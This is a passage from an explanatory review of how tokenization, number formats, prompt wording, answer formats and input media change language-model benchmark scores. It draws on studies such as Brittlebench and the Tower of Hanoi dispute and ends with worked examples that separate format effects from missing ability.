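Later versions of GPT-3.5 were just as sensitive to the grouping. The effect was small in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model.

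### Unusual splits of ordinary text

Adding commas changes the text as well as the tokens. With an open model, researchers can keep every character the same and change only the tokens, for example by feeding in "cat" as "c" and "at". Zheng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) on 20 benchmarks, with three models trained only on the tokenizer's usual splits. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

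| Model | Usual tokens | Random splits | Single characters | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 24.0 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% | 29.1 points |

Across the 20 benchmarks, Qwen kept 91% of its original performance when the text was encoded as single characters, Llama 79% and OLMo 62%. These percentages include the points a model can earn by guessing, about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. OLMo kept about half of its MMLU score but only a sixth of its lead over guessing. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that models are less tied to their tokenizers than people thought is fair for Qwen, but not for OLMo.

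Most of this robustness appears when developers train a model to follow instructions. Before that stage, models that received text as single characters wrote garbled replies such as "I aam glade tio hear", even when the reply suited the question. Zheng and colleagues think the unusual tokens resemble misspelled text, which a model without this training continues in the same style. A garbled reply is therefore poor evidence that a model did not understand the question.

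Some unusual splits improved Llama's scores. The arithmetic test used ten-digit numbers grouped from the right, and the other three tests used single characters.

| Task | Usual tokens | Other split |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Finding words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
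| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |

The arithmetic result agrees with the experiment on GPT-3.5, and it did not require adding commas. The other results are less convincing because the researchers built those tasks expecting the new splits to help. CUTE, one of their 20 standard benchmarks, also tests spelling and letter manipulation, but splitting its text into single characters lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%. Giving a model the letters one by one can make a letter task easier, but the unfamiliar input can hurt performance more than the separate letters help.

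### Counting letters

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on tasks that included counting the letters in a word. Without written reasoning, the models answered correctly for 97.7% of English words that were a single token, but only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%.

The tokenizer may explain little of this fall, because the researchers did not hold word length constant. Words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to count however they are split. The 97.7% also comes from just 44 answers. The difference between 46.2% and 75% does not measure the benefit of reasoning, because the two figures apparently come from different sets of models. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest, ran only without reasoning.

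A better test in the same paper compares the English words with strings of random letters of the same lengths. Tokenizers cut random letters into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. If the number of tokens were the problem, the random strings should be harder. The table shows how the five models that could run without reasoning performed after seeing four solved examples.

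| Model | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.0% |

All but the smallest model did better on random strings. This suggests that the difficulty comes from tokens that contain several letters, not from the number of tokens. For example, Gemma 4 received "undeclared" as unde|cl|ared and counted 11 letters instead of ten. Larni and colleagues also point out that random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but this is weaker evidence because those strings are usually shorter.

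*CharBench* (2025) tested a related task, counting how often one letter occurs in a word. It found that accuracy depended strongly on the true number of occurrences and less on how the tokenizer split the word, so the way tokenization hides letters from the model is only part of the problem.

Tokens also do not have to make counting impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a model could get exact counts by adding up the letters in each token. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the number of r's is:

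r's in "straw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 2 = 3

A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the number of r's in every token. The proof does not establish whether ordinary training teaches a model these numbers or how to add them up.

### Replacing a word with itself

The same word can also be encoded by different tokens, and Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Say Anything but This* that this misleads models. In more than 11,000 trials, they asked open models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Sometimes a model wrote the same word again with different tokens, for instance by replacing the token for "February" that includes a leading space with the one that doesn't. They call this a phantom edit. In their view, the model treats the new token as a new word, so it carries out the instruction but the visible text stays the same. When they blocked the tokens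 responsible, phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5% of trials, and models more often chose a different word. They conclude that the tokenizer had been hiding an ability to replace words.

The tokens may have changed for a simpler reason. Many tokenizers use one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same word after a bracket. A model that copied a word instead of replacing it, but changed the brackets or spaces around it, would therefore have changed the tokens too. Blocking the tokens cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that cannot write "February" has to write something else either way. A better test would keep the character before each word the same in the question and the answer, so that copying would leave the tokens unchanged.

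### Unfamiliar digits and spelled-out numbers

In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, unfamiliar digits caused some of the largest losses in accuracy when the rest of the question stayed in English. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers translated the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the same script as the digits. Part of the difficulty therefore came from mixing scripts.

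The same researchers also kept the familiar digits but changed the punctuation. Americans write 922,436.38, while many Europeans write 922.436,38. When models could answer in any style, most did only somewhat worse with the less common conventions, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with all of them. Scores fell further when the answer had to follow the same convention as the question, and were lowest for the style with commas and periods swapped. Telling the models what each symbol meant hardly helped, but two solved examples raised performance by 20 to 60%. Many of these models could evidently do the arithmetic but had trouble writing the answer in the required style.

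Writing numbers out in words had a larger effect. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each in four formats. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Each received one solved example in the same format.

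| Format | Example | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% |

All three languages form 44 from words for forty and four, so the transparency of their number words is unlikely to explain their order. The models were probably trained on much less Spanish and Italian text. Italian also writes 44 as one long word, which a tokenizer may split in awkward places.

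De Varda's group then swapped plus and minus and measured which of a model's internal units were most responsible for the change in its answer. They did this separately for each format and compared the top 1% of units. The top units for numerals overlapped more with those for English (14.5% of the units in either set) than with those for Spanish (7.8%) or Italian (6.9%). Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish, but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant.

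On individual problems written in words, the answer was almost always wrong when the units for numerals contributed little to it. When they contributed a lot, it was right more often, though far from always. Many of these models can therefore add and subtract, but the number words often fail to activate the relevant units. The researchers do not know what calculation the units carry out, so they cannot tell whether the failure begins when the model processes the words or later. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correct answers at least as well as the units' contribution did.

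Some kinds of language model handle number words better than digits. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of values that a search engine can compare. Most did slightly better with "twenty-four" than with "24", although their accuracy was low with both.

Comparisons across languages need the same questions in each language. On *TASE*, a test of counting, reordering and letter structure by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 86.71% in English, 69.12% in Chinese and 67.83% in Korean. But counting the components of a Chinese character is a different task from counting the letters in an English word, so the gap may reflect harder questions as well as a weakness in Chinese and Korean.

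### Puzzles about unknown number words

Some puzzles in linguistics competitions give pupils a few numbers in an unfamiliar language and ask them to work out others. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) rewrote ten such puzzles as strings of letters or made-up words, so that a model could not simply recognize the language. They then gave them to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and a small model from DeepSeek.

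Number words usually leave out the operation. "Twenty-three" means 20 + 3 but has no word for "plus". The models often failed when the puzzles left the operations out, but o1-mini solved nearly all of them once the researchers added signs such as + and ×. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that models seem not to recognize that numerals have an implicit structure.

However, adding the signs does more than re-encode the question, because it shows whether the language adds, multiplies or subtracts, which a solver would otherwise have to work out. An unfamiliar symbol in the same place, which shows that there is an operation but not which one, did not reliably help, so the extra information probably accounts for much of the improvement.

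Simpler puzzles tested the other features of number systems one at a time. In one, AB is 51, AC is 57 and DB is 41, so DC must be 47. GPT-4 and o1-mini could solve it even with the order reversed, so that BA is 51. They also handled different bases and numbers written as words. None of these features was a serious obstacle by itself.

Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty with implicit structure. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six systems of number words, two of which put the units before the tens, as German does. They gave two Claude models about 50 examples from each system and asked for the names of 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly, but Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the six systems.

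Opus 4.8's apparent errors in the other two systems came from a mistake in the answer key. The researchers meant to put the multiplier before "thousand" only when it was one, but their program also did so for every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 163. They also left out three examples that might have revealed this odd rule. Opus 4.8 inferred the more natural rule, so Li and Sproat count its performance as perfect.

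The task was to name numbers, not to calculate with them. But the model still had to find the unstated structure that Bhattacharya's group thought models could not infer, and it could not have memorized the answers because the words were invented. The open challenge of 2025 therefore came from a limitation of the models of that time.

### How much reasoning helps

GPT-3.5 solved long sums by first rewriting them with commas. A current model can do something similar in its written reasoning before it answers, and it can also split a calculation into steps that each fit into a single pass. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of these methods. They gave eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, calculations with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator.

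Almost all the models were perfect at comparing and sorting numbers, and they were excellent at addition even with little or no reasoning. The weakness that commas exposed in 2023 had largely disappeared from the leading models. But without reasoning, no model scored above 60% on multiplication or division, measured roughly by the share of digits it got right before its first mistake. Reasoning improved these scores greatly, but a single calculation could take between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. If a tester allows only 2,000 tokens, the score will mostly reflect that limit. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models used a hidden calculator, so the models' unaided ability may be lower than the scores suggest.

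Reasoning helps less reliably with counting and spelling. Larni's group tested Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes, words that read the same backwards. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when it was given four solved examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when it was given none. For Gemma 4 31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the easier tasks.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) also compared the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not raise the median number of identical items that models could count, though some models did much better with it and others much worse. The paper's explanation is that written reasoning works as an external memory for values that a model can name and find again, such as a running total in a calculation. In a row of identical items, nothing marks which ones the model has already counted.

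### What a calculator cannot fix

A calculator or a short program removes most of the remaining weaknesses in arithmetic and spelling. The hardest task in *SyntaxBench* was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, although one line of code does it perfectly. A low score without tools is a poor guide to what a model can do with them.

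But a model has to understand the question before it can write the right program, because if it infers the wrong rule, its code will reliably apply that rule. Li and Sproat also asked the Claude models to write code that would name the numbers. Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of them right this way and did better in some of the systems when it reasoned without code. Opus 4.8 did almost perfectly either way.

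Reddy's group tested models on arithmetic in unfamiliar digits only when they had to answer at once, without written reasoning or tools. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly converted every test number from 18 of the 20 other scripts into familiar digits. If it could do this equally well within a problem, a calculator would remove almost all of its large losses in accuracy in those scripts. In Osmanya, a rare script for writing Somali, it converted only 7% of the numbers correctly, so it would usually enter the wrong numbers into a calculator.

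## Wording, layout, answer format and medium of benchmark questions

Benchmark writers have to choose how to word the instructions, how to label the options and what form the answer should take. Most researchers pick one version and report one score, even though these choices can change it.

### The largest difference and the typical one

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 tasks that involved picking an option or sorting texts into categories. They varied only the capital letters, spaces, punctuation and list labels in the prompt (the text a model receives). On a single task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. In one example, a model sorting passages by whether they involved gender, profession, race or religion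 got 4.3% right when the prompt had colons after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% right when it had no colons.

For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the largest spread between the best and worst of 320 formats on any of the 53 tasks was 56.2 points, which shows how badly an unlucky choice of format can mislead. The median spread was much smaller, so on half of the tasks the best and worst formats were no more than 6.4 points apart. Trying more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of the tasks.

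In tests by Sclar's group, making one small change to the format, such as using a different separator, usually moved accuracy by less than five points. How often it moved accuracy by five points or more depended on the scoring method. This happened in 11% of cases when the group compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and in 24%, more than twice as often, when they checked whether the reply began with the right answer.

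A comparison that gives every model the same format can still be unfair, because the format may suit one model better than another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one format, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least two points with another.

Many benchmarks show the model a few solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters for separating these examples and changed nothing else. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could move any model in their ranking to first place by choosing the right character.

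GPT-4o had an even larger spread, 46 points. It scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", only eight points better than guessing. But its average over all the characters was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. Most of the other characters lowered its score far less, so the spread is a poor guide to what a tester should expect.

Telling Qwen2.5-7B which character separates the examples in the prompt raised its score by 14.2 points. This instruction contains no information about law or medicine, so the model must already have been able to answer many of the questions it had got wrong.

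### Newer models and altered questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models still have this problem by altering the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, on average, with the most harmful alteration of each kind.

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and similar changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
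|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors and similar changes lowered the two commercial models' scores about as much as those of the open models. Extra quotation marks or blank lines hardly affected the commercial models but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. But when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, three of the most harmful word-level changes still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 when it didn't.

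Romanou's group also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the alterations. They counted each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and split the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A benchmark with only one version of each question cannot distinguish between these two models, which both score 80%. One always gets the same 80 out of 100 questions right, so all of its variance (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) is between questions. The other gets every question right in 80% of its versions, so all of its variance, also 0.16, is within questions.

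Variance between versions of the same question made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once, and a model can answer the same question differently by chance.

A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it includes cases where two similar models merely swapped places. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, one swap between neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. The average was between 0.87 and 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and new lines. Readers of benchmark papers often cannot tell whether a small lead reflects a real difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak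 and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

Sometimes the format changes only whether the scoring program recognizes a correct answer. For *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four open models to questions from seven benchmarks. Mehta used five templates that specified different answer forms, including plain text, labelled fields and JSON (a notation programs use to exchange data). The table shows how much each model's results varied between templates, averaged over the benchmarks.

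| Model | Spread in accuracy (points) | Spread in share of readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Although the JSON template prohibited any other formatting, Phi-4 started 85% of its replies with a marker for computer code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON answers and gave the model a score of 0.7%. Random guessing would average about 31% on these seven benchmarks, since most of them offer only two to five options, so 0.7% is far below chance, though Mehta calls it near random. A score that low usually points to a problem with the scoring.

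Phi-4 failed to follow an instruction, which matters to a company whose software needs JSON, but that failure doesn't show whether Phi-4 knows the science in the questions. The test also cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which left little room for an answer when the template asked for reasoning first.

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and template, accuracy rose by about eight points for every ten-point rise in the share of answers the scoring program could read. This rise is partly automatic, because the program marks every unreadable answer wrong. Still, much of the apparent loss of ability disappears once the program can read the answers.

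Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with another language model that saw the question, the correct answer and the reply.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The usual rules compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. If a model is about to write "The correct answer is B", it may give all four letters a low probability as its first word, and the most probable of them may not be B. However, in Hu and Frank's grammar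 test, probabilities reflected a model's ability better than its answers did, so neither method is always right.

A rule-based scorer can also avoid this problem. On a mathematics benchmark, the rule-based program could recognize different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were about as stable as those of the language model judge. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge.

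Rankings became more stable too. For the same four open models, the average agreement between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, where 1 means an identical order. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that ranking also includes three commercial models, and a ranking is more stable when it mixes clearly stronger and weaker models.

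Hua and colleagues make a strong case that many reported differences are scoring errors, but their human check shows that some are not. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether people judged the answer correct. The average score can still stay the same, because a template that makes one answer wrong may make another right. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports this pattern in four models. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question, and interactions between templates and questions accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results.

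A model that does not know the answer may guess, and any change in wording can change the guess, so a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of hidden ability. Guessing would explain why only 52% of the GPQA questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates, compared with 86% of the easier ARC-Challenge questions. Romanou and colleagues also found that alterations caused more than half of the variance on GPQA. They think this is because many models are now about equally good at it, but guessing is at least as plausible an explanation for such hard questions.

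Hua's results and those in *Brittlebench* conflict less than they seem to. Hua's templates paraphrased the questions and changed the answer format but did not add typing errors, and paraphrasing did little harm to most models' scores in *Brittlebench* either. Some of the other losses in *Brittlebench* could be scoring errors, because the models had to reply with an option's letter.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause of prompt sensitivity inside small models of up to four billion parameters. Prompts with the same meaning produced similar internal values in the early layers but less similar ones in the later layers. The template usually affected the model's scores for possible next tokens more than the question did. This may matter less than it sounds, since a template can raise or lower the scores of all the options together without changing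 which one scores highest.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

Multiple-choice questions avoid many scoring problems, but they let a model earn points by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its expected score is:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

After a correction for guessing, a score of 40% means that the model knows only 20% of the answers. By the same formula, GPT-4o knew 71% of the answers on MMLU when "@" separated the examples in the prompt and 11% when "?" did. Its knowledge cannot have changed that much, so the formula does not correct for other effects of format.

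The formula also assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer can't rule out any of the options. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question. It will score 60%, which the formula will convert to an estimate that it knows 47%. In mathematics, a model may also find the answer by trying each option in the equation. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate what a model could produce without seeing the options, which matters when multiple-choice biology tests inform decisions about safeguards.

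Asking for a free answer instead of offering options removes any effect of the options' order or labels. Hua and colleagues mention that changing the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. But free answers need a better scorer, because a correct answer can be worded in different ways. They also test a somewhat different skill. For example, a doctor without a list of four possible diagnoses has to think of the right one, not just recognize it.

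### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about answer formats concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

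*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models by having them write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but every model failed almost completely once there were enough disks, typically around eight (255 moves). Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapses when problems become too complex.

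In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the test. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", and a scoring program cannot distinguish that decision from a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did very well, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

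Answer length poorly explains the failures at eight disks. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and Apple allowed up to 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they ended their answers early. But in the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with eight disks came at around move 40, and stopping early would not produce a wrong move.

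Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of the list of moves, tests a different skill, so it does not settle the matter either. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write the program if it remembers the method, but to write out the moves it has to apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake. Apple's researchers found that models did no better when the prompt contained the method. They saw this as evidence of a deeper limitation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models already knew the method and made mistakes in carrying it out.

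A small chance of a mistake on each move can look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time (0.99³¹), but with eight disks only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors do not follow this simple rule, because they are not independent. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens add up, and that the model goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest case, their formula for accuracy is:

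accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

Here *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. The table compares the two rules when *c* is the number of moves and *r* is 0.0001. The percentages are calculated examples, not test results.

| Disks | Moves | 1% chance of error on each move | Errors that add up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 100% |
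| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 1% |

The second rule produces near-perfect scores followed by a steep fall, much like Apple's results, although the model is the same at five disks and at eight. Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula on eight kinds of repetitive task with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but was less accurate in some cases and failed completely in one.

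Apple's researchers rejected a related explanation, that models fail because they pick each token partly at random. With this randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 still failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at eight disks. But that does not rule out Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because the inaccuracies they describe are inside the model and remain without the randomness.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is further evidence against the length limit as the cause of the failures, but it cannot show that the model reasons badly, because one mistake in 255 moves ruins the solution.

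Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with the mistakes themselves. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used a separate request for each move and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability:

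*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99% and a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move falls from one in 100 to about one in 100 million. Fairly small models that didn't write out their reasoning were good enough. This suggests that the models could easily make individual moves but had difficulty making hundreds in a row without a mistake. But the whole system deserves credit for the success, because the scaffold (the software around the model) divided up the work and filtered out errors.

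Lawsen was clearly right about another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple gave the models a zero for not solving it. Apple's researchers removed these cases and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size. It even solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

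Research from 2026 suggests that models without tools still have difficulty with long sequences. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often get further with the Tower of Hanoi than with other puzzles, because its solution repeats a pattern, but eventually lose track. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks by giving models the method and having them write down the position after every move. On a different task, predicting the next step of a long sequence, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed at the greatest length without tools, but were nearly perfect with them.

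Apple's test found a weakness, but "reasoning" is too broad a name for it. The move lists measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure without help or mistakes, but they poorly measure whether it understands the puzzle.

### Grids as text or as pictures

The medium of a question can also change the task. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, unrelated to ARC-Challenge) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People see the grids as pictures, while language models often receive them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

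In a picture of a grid, a vertical line is as easy to see as a horizontal one. When a grid 20 cells wide is written out as text, neighboring cells in a horizontal line are still next to each other, but those in a vertical line are 20 cells apart. In Zhang and Norman's terms, the picture represents externally which cells touch, while the text leaves the solver to represent this internally.

A picture is not automatically easier, though, because the model first has to identify the colour and position of every cell. The answer must match the correct grid exactly, so one misread cell can make it wrong even if the model has found the rule. Testers can check for misreading by having the model copy the grid from the picture into digits, much as Reddy's group tested whether models could read unfamiliar numerals before attributing their errors to arithmetic.

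## How to tell a format effect from a lack of ability

If a model copies a grid correctly but still gives the wrong solution, misreading the grid did not cause the error. Testers can run similar checks for most formats, but how much a check shows depends on which other explanations it rules out.

### What each design can show

Experiments on people and on language models have mostly used four designs.

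| Design | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare different groups or finished models | Chinese and American children counting | Where a gap begins and ends | Which of the many differences between the groups caused it |
| Train models that differ only in their tokenizer | Single digits or groups of three | How a format affects learning | Whether a particular model has a skill that its score hides |
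| Give one test-taker two formats | Long sums with and without commas | How much the format changes the score | Whether the new format removed an obstacle or did part of the task |
| Give several test-takers two formats each | Dutch and French speakers saying or typing answers | Whether a format affects some more than others | A loss that all of them share |

The experiment with Dutch and French speakers shows why it helps to vary both the people and the format. The Dutch speakers may have been better at arithmetic than the French speakers, and everyone may have been slower at typing than at speaking. But neither difference would explain why typing changed which order of the two numbers the Dutch speakers found easier, but didn't change it for the French speakers.

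### A worked example

Suppose two invented models, A and B, solve addition problems with and without commas in the numbers.

| Model | Without commas | With commas | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| B | 72% | 75% | 3 points |

B leads by 12 points without commas, and A leads by 15 points with them. A tester who used only one format would pick a winner with confidence, and the choice of format would decide which. The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

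(90 − 60) − (75 − 72) = 30 − 3 = 27 points

If each score comes from 100 different questions, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points for the interaction and 13 for B's lead without commas. The interaction is therefore real, but B's lead might be due to chance. Using the same questions in both formats usually narrows the margin for the gains, because a question that is hard in one format tends to be hard in the other.

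Percentage points can also show an interaction between model and format that disappears when the same results are expressed as odds. Suppose a new format raises a weak model from 50% to 70% and a strong one from 90% to 95.5%. The weak model gains far more points, but the odds of a right answer rise by about the same factor, 2.3, for both (from 1 to 2.3, and from 9 to 21). A and B do not have this problem because their order reverses, which no change of scale can undo.

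Now take two other models, C and D, which score 88% and 76% with commas. Without commas, each scores 20 points lower, at 68% and 56%. C leads by 12 points in both formats, so the interaction is zero and either format would rank the models correctly. But with a pass mark of 70%, both models pass with commas and fail without them. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities, which compare a model with a fixed mark rather than with other models. Someone who saw only the scores without commas would have no sign that the format had lowered them.

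### Where the gap should appear

The most direct way to test a performance gap is to put the same questions in a different format and see whether the gap shrinks. If it does not, a real lack of ability is more likely, but only to the extent that the new format removed the suspected obstacle.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes two cases in which psychologists used this test and got opposite results. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. They apparently expected objects to fall, and dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands. In the second case, chimpanzees raised among people had not learned to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts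 are unsuited to it, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a lack of linguistic ability the more likely explanation.

If a model still fails after one re-encoding, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the tester may have changed the wrong thing. Telling models the name of an unfamiliar script did not improve their arithmetic in it, but giving them a key to its digits helped a lot. A tester who had tried only the name would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do the arithmetic.

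A format effect should also be absent where the formats are the same. Suppose half of the questions for A and B have no number larger than 999, including the answer. These questions contain no commas in either format.

| Model and format | No number above 999 | Larger numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without commas | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| A, with commas | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B, without commas | 75% | 69% | 72% |
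| B, with commas | 75% | 75% | 75% |

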